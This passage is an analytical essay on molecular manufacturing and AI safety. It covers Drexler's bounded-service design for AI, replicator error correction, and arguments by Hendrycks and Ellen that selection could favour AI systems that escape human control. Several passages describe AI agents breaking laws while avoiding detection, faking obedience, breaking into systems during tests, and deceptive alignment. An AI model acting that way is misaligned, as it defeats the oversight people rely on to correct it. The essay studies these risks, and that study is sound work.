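| Area | Likely net effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Material wealth | Modest benefit | Goods become cheaper, but extra wealth matters less as people get richer |
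| Environment | Very large benefit | Cheap solar panels, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air |
| Military affairs | Uncertain, perhaps a benefit | Precise weapons might replace nuclear ones, but rogue groups could also arm themselves |
| Other surveillance | Unclear | More security and less privacy |
| AI | Harm, possibly large | Faster computers leave less time to train an AI system safely |
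| Space travel | Large benefit, but not urgent | Lighter and cheaper spacecraft |

The AI entry rests on the concern Yudkowsky and Bostrom had raised about cheap computing. Umbrello and Baum added that better surveillance might offset some of the harm by revealing groups that develop AI carelessly. They set grey goo aside as too unlikely to affect the total, since few people want to destroy all life and those few probably lack the skill. They leaned towards a net benefit, mainly because climate change is a well-established danger and the other dangers are more speculative, but they warned that further study could easily reverse this conclusion.

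They also objected that Bostrom's case for developing AI first assumes that nanotechnology would do net harm. His case doesn't need that assumption, because a technology can do more good than harm and still carry a risk of catastrophe that a friendly AI would reduce.

The balance has shifted since 2018. When Umbrello and Baum wrote, solar power still couldn't compete with fossil fuels in most of the world, but ordinary factories have since made solar panels cheap. AI has also become far more capable, which makes the AI entry look more important and weakens the assumption that people who want to build grey goo will lack the skill. Umbrello and Baum also treated the areas as separate when they added them up, which they acknowledged was a simplification. For example, an AI system that helps a rogue group design molecular weapons belongs in two areas.

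In 2022 a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, proposed a small, separate field of nanotechnology strategy, with two or three people giving it at least half their time within three years. He described his probabilities as rough and unstable guesses, and they reflect what people expected of AI at the time. He put the chance that advanced nanotechnology was possible at all at somewhere between 20 and 70 per cent. He gave it a 1 to 2 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, arriving first. To estimate the chance that it would arrive by 2040 after transformative AI, he multiplied three guesses:

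0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.03.

The first number is the chance of transformative AI by 2040, the second is the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and the third is the chance that it would then follow by 2040. The two routes together gave 4 to 5 per cent.

The first number is probably the most out of date. Raising it to 80 per cent and leaving the others unchanged gives 16 per cent instead of 3, and nearly all the chance of seeing advanced nanotechnology by 2040 then comes through AI. The researcher thought that nanotechnology strategy would be much less useful in that case, because transformative AI would make it hard to plan for anything after it. But it would also be more important for a few people to understand both subjects.

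### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

The most direct work towards Drexler's original idea comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. It began as Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Freitas and Merkle, who spent years working out how to keep replicators safe, have co-written its recent papers. The company's researchers practise mechanosynthesis, making chemical bonds by pushing atoms into place instead of mixing chemicals and letting them collide.

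An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp point across a flat surface and maps the surface from the tiny current that crosses the gap between them. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that reverses this arrangement. Tall molecules stand on a flat silicon surface, and a silicon chip with a flat tip moves above them. Each molecule acts as the sharp point that maps the chip, and it can also react with the chip.

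In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported using the method to build with carbon, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. Their tool is a tiny cage of atoms on three legs, with two carbon atoms on top and an iodine atom as a cap. The operators first remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to bond. They remove the iodine with a voltage, line up the tool, set the voltage to zero and bring the chip closer in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair. When the carbon bonds to the silicon, they draw the chip back, which breaks the bond between the carbon and the cage and leaves the carbon on the chip.

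Placing the first pair of carbon atoms worked 184 times out of 197, and placing a second pair beside it worked 71 times out of 73. Adding a pair to the first to make a chain of four atoms worked 45 times out of 49, and extending the second pair in the same way worked 27 times out of 32. If the steps succeed or fail independently, all four will work in a row about 70 per cent of the time. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms.

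Drexler's assembler was to have up to a billion atoms. Placing a billion atoms in pairs with an even chance of making no mistake would require a failure rate of about one in 720 million. The best of these steps failed about once in 37 tries. A builder who can find and fix mistakes needs much less accuracy, and there has been some early progress towards fixing them. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, describes removing silicon atoms as well as adding carbon. On bare silicon, the original tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 tries. The team replaced one atom in the tool's cage and shortened its legs, and the new tool pulled out a silicon atom in all 163 tries. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence, and to pick up stray atoms that an earlier step had left on the surface.

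Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) called the carbon work a step forward but not yet a molecular assembler. The system is also very far from grey goo, because it needs an extremely good vacuum, temperatures mostly around four degrees above absolute zero, molecules that chemists have prepared in advance, and a large microscope to move them. These requirements are part of the method and did not have to be added for safety. They support Drexler's later view that a useful machine would begin, and probably remain, dependent on its surroundings.

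The company's history is less reassuring about how much warning the world would get. In Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), one of the company's scientists wrote that it had for years filed patent applications instead of publishing journal articles. Patents are public, but they give warning only if someone reads them. The 2022 proposal assumed that progress would probably be obvious long in advance, and named surprisingly fast work with scanning microscopes as perhaps the most likely exception.

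### One field or two

Official "nanosafety" would not fill this gap, because it mostly tests whether small particles in coatings, cosmetics and industrial powders harm people who breathe or touch them. Those tests cannot predict what the owner of a nanofactory will build. As Umbrello and Baum point out, such particles are dangerous because they are small and chemically reactive, whereas molecular manufacturing would mostly make larger objects from familiar materials.

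Very few people work on the safety of molecular manufacturing. In 2015 Open Philanthropy found only a few small non-profits that focused on the technology, and doubted how much policy research could achieve while experts disagreed about whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. AI safety has teams at the leading AI companies, in government institutes and at universities. Merging the two fields would therefore add a handful of nanotechnology safety researchers to a much larger group.

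Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives a broad reason for one research field. He argues that AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering all pose the same recurring challenge, because deeper understanding gives small groups more power to do harm. He thinks the fundamental issue with superintelligence is how much power it confers, and that it matters little whether the system obeys its owner or acts for itself. If he is right, people who study how societies keep dangerous knowledge from those who would misuse it could work on all these technologies together. But the problems they would share are political and security problems, and studying those wouldn't help an engineer who has to choose an AI system's goals or design a fabricator. Nielsen's argument also conflicts with Peterson and colleagues' remedy of spreading powerful technology widely, which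 would give more small groups a chance to misuse it.

The Foresight Institute already combines the two subjects in its funding. Its call for proposals *AI-first science*, which closed on 31 October 2026, offered money for "automated nanotechnology", including AI tools that design and simulate molecular machines, and welcomed work on defences and safety frameworks. The call is part of a wider programme, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which typically gives grants of $30,000 to $100,000 and offers office space and computing in San Francisco and Berlin. Foresight thinks nanotechnology is short of funding because it crosses too many disciplines for universities and is too early for investors. A programme with AI money and AI expertise might well help with that.

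The programme's rules also show the possible drawbacks of a merger. Foresight judges every proposal partly on how far it would reduce existential risk from AI, and prefers results within one to three years, so a chemist with a good plan for detecting illicit nanofactories in the 2040s would do badly on both criteria. Grantees must also publish their code, data and results. Publishing helps rivals trust a shared shield, but a program that designs working molecular machines would be as useful to an attacker as to anyone else. Specialists in nanotechnology safety might have asked for an exception.

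The case for sharing work on secure computing, monitoring that protects privacy, and treaties is good. The case for sharing a budget or a set of criteria is much weaker, because researchers would then study only the nanotechnology questions that fit the larger field's priorities. A few specialists with their own funding, working closely with AI safety researchers, would probably keep most of the benefit at little cost. They could start straight away by helping to test AI models. AI companies already ask biologists and chemists to test whether their models could help someone make a weapon, but few of those experts would recognise a workable design for a molecular machine.

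## 2018 to 2026: Drexler's attempt to design autonomy out of AI

In January 2015 Drexler, then a visiting academic at Oxford, discussed molecular manufacturing with two Open Philanthropy researchers, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), the technology had no technical safety agenda of the kind AI had. Drexler still saw deliberate misuse, not accidents, as the danger. He thought preventing misuse was mainly an institutional problem, since someone had to ensure that people built only nanofactories with a narrow range of products. Over the next four years he argued that engineers could bring AI into much the same position.

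### Services instead of an agent

Drexler presented the idea in a London talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), and in a book-length report of the same name (2019). He thought writers on AI risk had modelled advanced AI on people, the intelligent systems they knew best. They imagined a single agent with lasting goals that learns, acts and improves itself. But the AI systems companies were building performed tasks for customers. Drexler called this providing a service, which meant doing what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". He expected services to spread until they covered everything people can do, including developing new services, and named the result comprehensive AI services.

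His clearest example is a translation program, which takes in one string of characters and puts out another. The program should know chemistry to translate a chemistry book well, and knowing history and human motives would help with other books. The best translator might therefore know more than any person. But it would only translate. *Book Review*, a 2019 essay on the report, points out that the program wouldn't even want to become better at translating.

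In Drexler's proposal, other systems would improve each AI system. AI research consists of many fairly narrow technical tasks, such as choosing the layout of a neural network, and by 2018 automated systems already did some of these better than people. As developers automated more of them, AI would improve faster and faster without any program rewriting itself. Drexler stressed that learning and competence are separate in software. A company can train a model, freeze it and sell the frozen version.

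Larger jobs would need several services. In the report's plan for engineering design, one program discusses with users what they want to build, and a second turns the discussion into a technical specification. Others propose designs, simulate them and score the results. Designs that pass this screening compete before anyone builds them. No program in this chain has the job of changing itself or steering the world towards some outcome.

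Drexler also wanted a system's objective to count the cost of the resources it uses. Suppose a service that uses r units of computing produces work of quality 1 − 1/r, and each unit costs c. Its score is

S(r) = 1 − 1/r − cr,

which is highest when r = 1/√c. If c is 0.0001, the service does best with 100 units and would lower its score by taking more. A better optimiser would keep closer to 100. This is what Drexler meant when he wrote, "The stronger the optimization, the stronger the constraints."

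If c is zero, though, more computing always raises the score, so the score doesn't limit how much computing the service uses. A service is therefore bounded only if its designers penalize or limit its use of everything it could use. For example, using a password that it finds in somebody's files doesn't lower its score unless the designers thought to penalize that.

### The nanofactory and the service

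Drexler has said little about how this proposal relates to his work on nanotechnology. In the London talk he remarked that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that now the reverse was true. His essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which was out by January 2026, mentions atomically precise manufacturing as a longer-term prospect. Neither the talk nor the essay compares an AI service with a nanofactory. The comparison below is inferred from the two designs, though at least one reader of the report has drawn a similar analogy.

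| Function | Wild replicator | Nanofactory's fabricators | Autonomous agent | AI service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Carries its own blueprint | Receive instructions from outside | Keeps a lasting goal | Receives a task that ends |
| Supplies | Digests what it finds | Receive purified feedstock | Gathers money, computers and access | Has a fixed budget |
| Reach | Travels | Stay fixed in place | Acts wherever it can | Uses channels its operators open |
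| Survival | Has a protective shell | Rely on the factory's casing | Protects its own operation | Starts on request and stops |
| Copying and improvement | Builds copies of itself | Build parts for other products | Copies or rewrites itself | Gets upgrades from its developers |
| Useful skill | Fabrication | Fabrication | Planning and problem-solving | Planning and problem-solving |

In both nanofactories and AI systems, the designer keeps the skill that customers pay for and leaves out the abilities that would let the system operate autonomously. A table in Drexler's report lists self-modification, continuous existence and action in the wider world as necessary for organisms but optional for engineered systems. This applies to nanofactories as well as translation programs.

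The difference in the last row of the comparison makes the AI design less secure than the fabricator design. A fabricator builds only what its instructions describe, so being good at fabrication doesn't help it acquire a shell or a digestive system. But an AI system that can plan can also look for ways to acquire what its designers left out.

Both designs leave people as the main danger. In the report's preface, Drexler suggests that what AI systems might choose to do is a fairly tractable problem, and draws attention to what humans might choose to do with them. A nanofactory could presumably build a wild replicator if someone supplied the design, and the report acknowledges that comprehensive AI services could likewise build a dangerous agent.

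The difficulty of designing a replicator gives some protection in nanotechnology, but there is less protection in AI because AI services can help with the design. Hardware may not be much of an obstacle either. Drexler compared the human brain with a machine that cost $150,000 in 2017 and performed about 10^15 operations a second. Recognising images at a human pace took about 10^10 operations a second, or a hundred-thousandth of the machine's capacity. If the same work takes a thousandth of the brain's capacity, the machine has about 100 times the capacity of the brain. The estimate is rough because nobody knows how much of the brain the task uses, but Drexler's other comparisons also favoured the machine.

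### Would people still want agents?

At the London talk, someone asked whether a system with both general learning and broad competence would be more useful than one with either alone, which would be a reason to build agents. "Agents are great," Drexler replied, adding that the question was what kind and for what scope. He counted a self-driving car as an agent, because it plans and acts, and also as a service, because its trip ends. But he didn't think learning everything from organic chemistry to tennis was a single task that anyone could train a system to do.

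Drexler also expected powerful people to keep important decisions for themselves. A missile defence system has to react faster than a person can, so its owners will let software control it. Military strategy unfolds more slowly, which leaves time for people to decide. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a general who wants to stay in charge will prefer to choose among them.

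Competition may weaken that preference. *Drexler on AI Risk* calls military AI an especially risky case, because the incentive to get ahead of rivals is strong and goals that are hard to specify probably have workable substitutes. Private gain is another motive, since an agent told to make money with very little supervision could be worth a great deal to its owner even if it produced nothing the economy needed. Drexler accepted in the report that people may well build such money-maximisers and that they present particularly difficult problems. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a mostly sympathetic guide, still lists when people might want agents among the questions he has left underexplored.

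### Can services add up to an agent?

A set of services might behave like an agent even though none of its parts does. Drexler wrote in the report that there is no bright line between agents and other systems, and he called for more study of how linked services might develop unintended, risky behaviour.

Drexler's main reply is that a group of systems doesn't have to share a goal. A customer of two competing services can ask one to criticise the other's work, which is impossible with a single agent. A program that works as a fixed function, giving an output for each input, also can't negotiate a secret deal. By 2023 Drexler had developed this into his "open agency model", in which several AI models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose with the critics' help, and separate agents carry out parts of the chosen plan. The critics have no memory of earlier rounds, so they can't form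 a relationship with the systems they judge.

This arrangement makes a conspiracy harder, but planners and critics may still make the same mistakes, as coding agents from different vendors did in a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment. If a company saves money by using one model for both roles, with different instructions for each, the mistakes will probably overlap even more.

The people who use AI services can also supply the lasting goals that the services lack. Drexler noted that an organisation may aggressively pursue money, influence and its own survival even if every AI service it uses has a bounded task. A company like this is an agent in the sense that worries AI-risk writers. Laws and rival companies restrain it now, but they may become less effective once it can plan and act much faster than regulators and rivals.

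### Goals inside a bounded task

The remaining objection is that a capable model providing a single service might pursue a goal of its own while it does its assigned work, or pursue the assigned goal in ways its operators would forbid. In 2019 Drexler answered that competition for efficiency would remove any computing spent on other things, so an optimised component would have no spare time "to daydream about world domination". This argument holds for a hidden project that uses a lot of computing, but a forbidden shortcut saves computing, so the same competition may reward it.

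In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler argues that people fear AI motives because every intelligence they have known evolved, and they expect AI to be similar. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he adds that animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, whereas developers train models to perform tasks, and a model's survival isn't part of the training objective. A model can reason about survival without being organised around it. Drexler concedes that the 2025 essay's title leaves out important qualifiers, and he lists deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, among the real risks that remain. He regards these risks as engineering and governance problems, not inevitable results of high capability.

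Drexler seems right that a capable system needn't have an animal's drive to survive. But his claim that bounded tasks don't give rise to subgoals such as acquiring resources is too strong. A deadline limits how long extra resources are useful to a system, but not what it might do to get them before the deadline. The agents that broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026 had bounded tasks.

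### From specialised services to general models

The first large change came a month after the report, when OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, developers trained large models on enormous amounts of text, and a single model could translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions.

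Reviewing the report four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler argued that his general picture still fitted, because companies used language models mainly for focused tasks and adapting a model to one task made it cheaper and more reliable. But he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought and that people would probably build them. He also accepted that language models significantly weakened his argument that combining so many abilities in one system would be very complicated. He warned that a model trained to imitate people could readily act out the worst kind of agent if prompted to.

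Building an agent from such a model takes little work. A language model returns some text and stops, but a programmer can write a loop that gives the model a goal and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the text specifies, adds the result to the text and prompts the model for the next step. Auto-GPT, released in 2023, did this with an existing model. By contrast, to turn a fabricator into grey goo, someone would have to add four complicated systems that nobody has built.

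By late 2026 the leading models worked as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In "My agents are working. Are yours?" (*Import AI 441*), Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services rather than as one inscrutable agent.

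Drexler doesn't regard the spread of such agents as a defeat. He describes "agentic" workflows as a way of organising tasks, and by his definition a program that works alone all day to repair software is still providing a service. The definition covers these agents, but the safety argument he built on it only partly applies to them. Companies generally train a model first and then deploy a frozen version, as he expected, and most agents stop when the job is done. However, a long task gives a system many more chances to choose a method nobody approved, and an agent with access to the internet and its user's accounts has few of the limits on supplies and reach that made a service resemble a fabricator.

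### Is the safer design cheaper?

In 2004 Drexler wrote that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replication. He later made a similar claim about AI services. His slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, describe autonomous general AI as "needlessly risky", and the report says such agents would be harder to build than services and would offer "no compelling value".

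The claim held for some parts of Drexler's design. A frozen model doesn't need the expensive computation of training while in use, and a small model adapted to one job is cheaper to run than a large one. In these respects, a company that wants to save money will also build something closer to Drexler's service.

The argument that the safer design is also cheaper failed for human supervision. Suppose a job has 60 steps and an agent takes a minute over each. If a person spends four minutes checking every step, an hour's work becomes five hours, four of them paid at human rates. Drexler never asked for this much checking. He thought people could guide and monitor AI from outside the fastest part of the work. If a person spends ten minutes on the plan and ten on the result, the job takes only 80 minutes. These figures are invented, but in both cases it would be cheaper to skip the checks. Pressure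 to cut costs therefore makes a nanofactory safer, because the manufacturer saves money by leaving out a replicator's shell, but it makes an AI system less safe, because the AI company's customers save money by leaving out the supervisor.

A safeguard that costs money needs some other support, and Drexler's later writing looks for it in the interests of the competitors. He argues that if AI could make the world's resources a thousand times larger, rivals would have much less reason to gamble on taking most of them. His calculation assumes that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm. Suppose a country can cooperate and keep half of the enlarged total, or try for 90 per cent and, if it fails, be left with half of today's. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure, q, satisfies

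q < ln(900/500) / ln(900/0.5) ≈ 0.08.

Cooperation is the better choice if the risk of failure is above about 8 per cent. Drexler recognises that wealth isn't the only concern and countries would also need defences they could trust and ways to verify what their rivals were doing.

He also says that the calculation applies to a single large move, not to a series of small steps. Companies adopted agents in small steps, with each release giving a model a few more tools or letting it work a little longer without supervision. None of these decisions looked like a bet on the future of the world, so an argument against such a bet gave them little reason to stop.

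## 2021 to 2024: Two arguments that reduce one danger to the other

Drexler thought engineers could leave autonomy out of both replicators and AI systems. Between 2021 and 2024, several writers argued that evolution might restore it. One of them concluded that nanotechnology safety is part of AI safety, because replicators threaten humanity only if they become intelligent. Others argued the reverse, that AI systems will escape control much as living things would, by varying and competing until the versions that spread best take over.

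### Grey goo as an alignment problem

"Grey Goo Requires AI", a 2021 post on the LessWrong forum by a blogger called harsimony, lists what a machine would need to copy itself in the wild. It would need a source of energy, a way to move, a copy of its blueprint and some way to decide what to do next. It would also have to identify the elements around it, dig them up and refine them, then make parts and assemble them. Engineers could do most of these things by the mid-twentieth century, and the decisions can be as simple as always going straight ahead.

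In the post, the danger comes from copying errors. An engineer gives a machine the instruction "Move West 1 km, make 1 copy, then repeat" and waits a few kilometres away to switch off the machines as they arrive. The first one comes on time, but the copies behind it are a metre apart instead of a kilometre, because a cosmic ray has deleted the "k". Driving home, the engineer passes another line of machines, which are heading north because one had a badly formed compass magnet.

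harsimony estimated that losing the "k" made the machine a thousand times fitter. The real advantage depends on how long copying takes. If a machine needs an hour to travel a kilometre and another hour to copy itself, the original doubles every two hours and the mutant roughly every hour. After a little more than a day, there would be 4,096 of the original machines and nearly 17 million mutants, provided both kinds found enough material. Machines a metre apart might well not find enough, in which case the mutation would be a handicap.

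The general argument has four steps:

1. No copying process is perfect, so some machines will differ from the original, and a few of the differences will help them spread.
2. Selection will preserve those differences. Given enough time, it could produce intelligence, as it did in humans.
3. Long before then, machines will copy themselves too fast and go where nobody wants them, because their decisions no longer match what their designers intended.
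4. This mismatch is "an AI alignment issue", so alignment research will solve it.

harsimony concluded that people could work on AI safety and stop treating nanotechnology as a separate threat. The post also predicts that AI will arrive first.

### How far error correction goes

Commenters replied that an engineer can make lasting mutations as rare as necessary. One contrasted machines with living things, mistakenly believing that living things have no error correction. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, describe enzymes that check each new letter of DNA and, if it doesn't fit, back up and replace it. Copying human DNA still leaves about one error in every hundred million letters, which is enough for evolution.

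Machines can do much better. Suppose every blueprint comes with a 128-bit check value, a number that depends on the whole blueprint. Before a machine builds anything, it recalculates the number and stops if the two don't match. A random corruption has no better chance of producing the right number than a guess does:

2^−128 ≈ 3 × 10^−39.

Among 10^30 corrupted copies, the expected number that slip through is therefore

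10^30 × 3 × 10^−39 = 3 × 10^−9,

or about three in a billion. At a billion atoms each, 10^30 machines would weigh about 20 billion tonnes, so an accident is unlikely to produce that many corrupted copies.

The calculation assumes that the check works. If the checking circuit fails in one machine out of a trillion, 10^18 of those corrupted blueprints get through, and the length of the check value hardly matters. But a broken circuit doesn't usually start a new line of machines, because the next generation has newly built circuits. These catch the corruption unless it removed the check and left everything else working. Encrypting the blueprint, as the Foresight guidelines recommend, makes that coincidence extremely unlikely.

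It also assumes that errors are random. A person who rewrites a blueprint can calculate a matching check value or leave the check out.

A check value only detects errors. A designer can repair them by comparing several copies, as Drexler proposed, but other methods need less extra data. In a 1991 newsgroup message, *Re: Hardware Error Checking*, Tom Schneider told Chris Phoenix, who had described a nanomachine designed to prevent mutation, that encoding the instructions was better than checking them against multiple copies. One code that spacecraft use adds 32 bytes to every 223 bytes of data, or about 14 per cent, and can repair up to 16 damaged bytes in each block. Keeping three copies adds 200 per cent.

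Ellery and Eiben wanted such codes for a machine that would copy itself on the Moon, reaching a population of about two million in 13 generations. They considered an error rate of one bit in 10^15 desirable. At that rate, if a blueprint contained a billion bits, one copy in a million would still have an error, or about two machines in the whole population. They therefore added other safeguards. The machines would need salt from Earth and metals from a central supply near the lunar south pole, and their neural networks would have fixed settings so that they couldn't learn. Even so, Ellery and Eiben thought a growing population would inevitably diverge to some extent, and said the codes might slow evolution rather than stop it.

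An error that gets through must also help the machine spread. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky measured this with Price's equation, which in its simplest form is

change in the average of a trait = Cov(relative fitness, trait).

A trait becomes more common to the extent that machines with more of it leave more copies. If the blueprints hardly vary, the covariance between the trait and the number of copies is close to zero, so the trait's frequency hardly changes.

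Some errors pass from one machine to the next without changing the blueprint. Yudkowsky called them prions, after the misshapen proteins that cause other proteins to lose their shape. A robot arm with an atom missing might build a second arm that lacks the same atom. The machines heading north in the LessWrong post would need an error of this kind, because the blueprint still described a good magnet and the next generation would otherwise have turned west again.

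Yudkowsky imagined a prion that cut a replicator's copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. The faster machines would take about 100 million generations, or 3,200 years, to double their numbers relative to the rest. By Drexler's figures, the descendants of one replicator copying at that speed would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. They would run out of matter long before selection made a noticeable difference. After that, they would make very few copies, and evolution would almost stop.

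This is a convincing reply to the idea that well-designed replicators would gradually evolve intelligence, but it is weaker against a single disastrous change. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined replicators that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. One mutation that disabled the circuit could start runaway replication without any gradual improvement. Ellery and Eiben, like Drexler, would protect such a limit with redundancy.

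A designer also has to choose these protections. harsimony cited the mathematician John von Neumann's self-replicating machine as an example of a design meant to allow mutation and growth in complexity. Freitas and Merkle explain that von Neumann was studying how machines might evolve to perform more complex tasks, so his design had to survive some mutations. An engineer with the opposite aim can make a machine that any mutation breaks. A careless engineer might not do this, and the artificial-life researchers Freitas worried about might not either.

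### Replicators that never evolve

Error correction makes accidental evolution unlikely, but it also preserves a dangerous design. If a replicator can do enormous harm without changing, the harm doesn't depend on it evolving intelligence.

One commenter imagined an airborne mould that lives on carbon dioxide and water and grows on every surface until it has used up the carbon dioxide in the air, which would freeze the planet. The commenter's rough precedent was *Azolla*, a floating fern that spread across the Arctic Ocean about 49 million years ago and may have helped to cool the climate. The air contains roughly as much carbon as all living things do, so the mould would have to about double the mass of life on Earth, and sunlight would limit how fast it could grow. People would have time to notice the mould, but they might be unable to kill it everywhere, even if it couldn't plan.

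Another commenter described a weapon that only follows rules, because a malicious designer has done all the thinking in advance. It looks like an ant, has a poisonous bite and copies itself in an hour from wood, plastic, grass or flesh. It hides in dark corners, and once there are a few copies, some leave so that nobody finds one large nest. The machines occasionally build a small drone to scatter more of them. If every machine copied itself each hour, one would become eight billion in 33 hours, about one for every person alive.

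Many computer viruses work this way. A virus may enter the same line of text into every box on every website it reaches. This requires no skill, though the virus's author may have needed great skill to find the flaw that the text exploits.

harsimony answered by narrowing the claim. Nanotechnology might still cause a catastrophe, but it could not end humanity without AI. To do that, it would have to outcompete people permanently for vital resources, "which would require outsmarting humanity in some sense".

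The history of extinction doesn't support this as a general rule. A skin fungus, which has no intelligence, has wiped out dozens of species of frog. People are much harder to exterminate than frogs, because they can build shelters, filter their air and study whatever is killing them. But this takes time, and if both sides' machines double every hour, an attacker with a ten-hour lead has about a thousand times as many.

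The argument wrongly counts every unintended behaviour as an alignment problem, which would make a jammed photocopier misaligned. AI alignment concerns the goals and behaviour of systems that make choices, whereas a machine that reads "1 m" instead of "1 km" needs an error-correcting code. The poisonous ants aren't misaligned, since they do what their maker intended. harsimony proposed dealing with malicious replicators in the same way as malicious AI, but a method that works on both would support the claim that the two dangers share a remedy, not that one reduces to the other.

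A more modest version of the argument is plausible. A replicator with a fixed program probably couldn't exterminate a society that already had good defences against it, because getting past them would take intelligence, either in the machine or in its designer. In the discussion, harsimony recommended shelters and "blue goo", meaning replicators that destroy grey goo. Somebody would have to design the blue goo before an attack, which is the kind of nanotechnology safety work that the post's argument was meant to make unnecessary.

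### Selection among AI systems

Evolution is a more serious possibility for AI, because developers change their systems constantly and on purpose. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that selection will shape AI systems as it shapes living things, and will favour those that expand their influence at people's expense.

He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread more than others. AI systems vary because companies, armies and private users adapt them to different purposes. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse designs, data and code, so the systems don't need to reproduce themselves. Some systems spread more widely because people prefer them.

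Something similar has already happened with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as it became slow and incompatible with newer websites, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Part of Chrome's design thus spread through a competitor's product, although no browser had a goal of spreading.

Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if its behaviour helps to spread its own information at the expense of others, whatever it intends. This definition is very broad. An AI system that takes over someone's job can be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also describes a system as behaving selfishly if it helps people, perhaps at their request, to develop more intelligent AI that happens to be harder for them to understand.

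In Hendrycks's main example, one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, plus some profitable illegal things. They will tend to earn more, so other companies will copy them. Managers will also check the agents' work less and less as months pass without a mistake. He concluded that making some AI systems safe is not enough, because less scrupulous ones will outcompete them.

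Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, so they are a poor guide to how strong selection is. Yudkowsky had made this point about companies. They compete, go bankrupt and sometimes produce offspring, but a new company resembles its parent only loosely, and people design most of its complicated features. AI systems are also mostly the work of designers, but unlike companies they are easy to copy exactly, and selection only has to favor some existing designs over others.

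A small example with invented figures shows how this might work. Suppose half of all AI agents obey the law and half break it when they expect to get away with it. The number of law-breaking agents grows by 20 per cent a year, and the number of law-abiding ones stays the same. Let z be 0 for an agent that obeys the law and 1 for one that breaks it, and let w be the number of agents next year for each one now. The average of w is 1.1, and Price's equation gives

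change in share = Cov(w, z) / 1.1 = 0.05 / 1.1 ≈ 0.045.

The law-breakers' share rises from 50 to about 54.5 per cent in a year, and to 86 per cent in ten. If regulators instead catch and remove enough of them that their number falls by 10 per cent a year, their share drops to 26 per cent after ten years. Only the treatment of the agents differs between the two cases.

Selection can therefore favour obedience as well as selfishness. Dog breeders have selected for obedience for thousands of years. Hendrycks accepted that people could resist the trend by shaping AI systems' motives, restricting their actions and building institutions that reward cooperation. He was still pessimistic because he thought that competition weakens all three and that people may select for the wrong thing without realising it. A system that only appears useful can spread as well as one that is useful, and a capable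 AI system might be able to fake obedience for longer than a dog can. His paper is a good warning about what competition does to safety, though it doesn't prove that selfish systems will win.

The safeguards against evolving replicators are of little use here. An error-correcting code prevents accidental changes, but AI developers change their systems deliberately, and each version they release will match its own check value.

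### Machinery that maintains itself

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and his student Remmelt Ellen made the stronger claim that if AI ever runs all the machinery that keeps it in existence, no design or institution can permanently keep it safe for people. They call the argument "substrate-needs convergence", where the substrate is the material a system is made of.

*deconfusing ai and evolution*, Ellen's later and fuller statement of it, concerns AI that could survive without people or any other living thing. Such a system would include mines, refineries, chip factories, power stations and data centres as well as software. The argument runs as follows:

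1. The system's parts wear out, so it has to keep building replacements.
2. Parts and programs vary, and some are better than others at getting themselves maintained or copied. Selection therefore acts inside a single AI system, even if it has no rivals.
3. Over time, the variants that help the machinery to last and grow will accumulate.
4. To stop this, the system would have to detect, predict and correct the effects of all its parts on the world. Those effects interact in too many ways for any controller to keep up.
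5. Machines and people need different conditions. Chip-making begins by melting silicon at about 1,400°C, and hardware can survive temperatures and pressures that people can't.
6. The machinery will therefore end up making the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever goals it began with.

The argument differs from Hendrycks's mainly in its claim that selection acts on parts. Ellen thought Hendrycks was roughly right about competing agents but had missed what happens within each one. If selection acts on parts, nothing in the system has to be selfish or even have a goal. Ellen suggested that much of the argument would apply to mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules.

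People also change their environment in ways they don't foresee. Supporters of the argument reply that self-sustaining machinery would not depend on the living world, but people do, so damaging it eventually hurts them and gives them a reason to stop.

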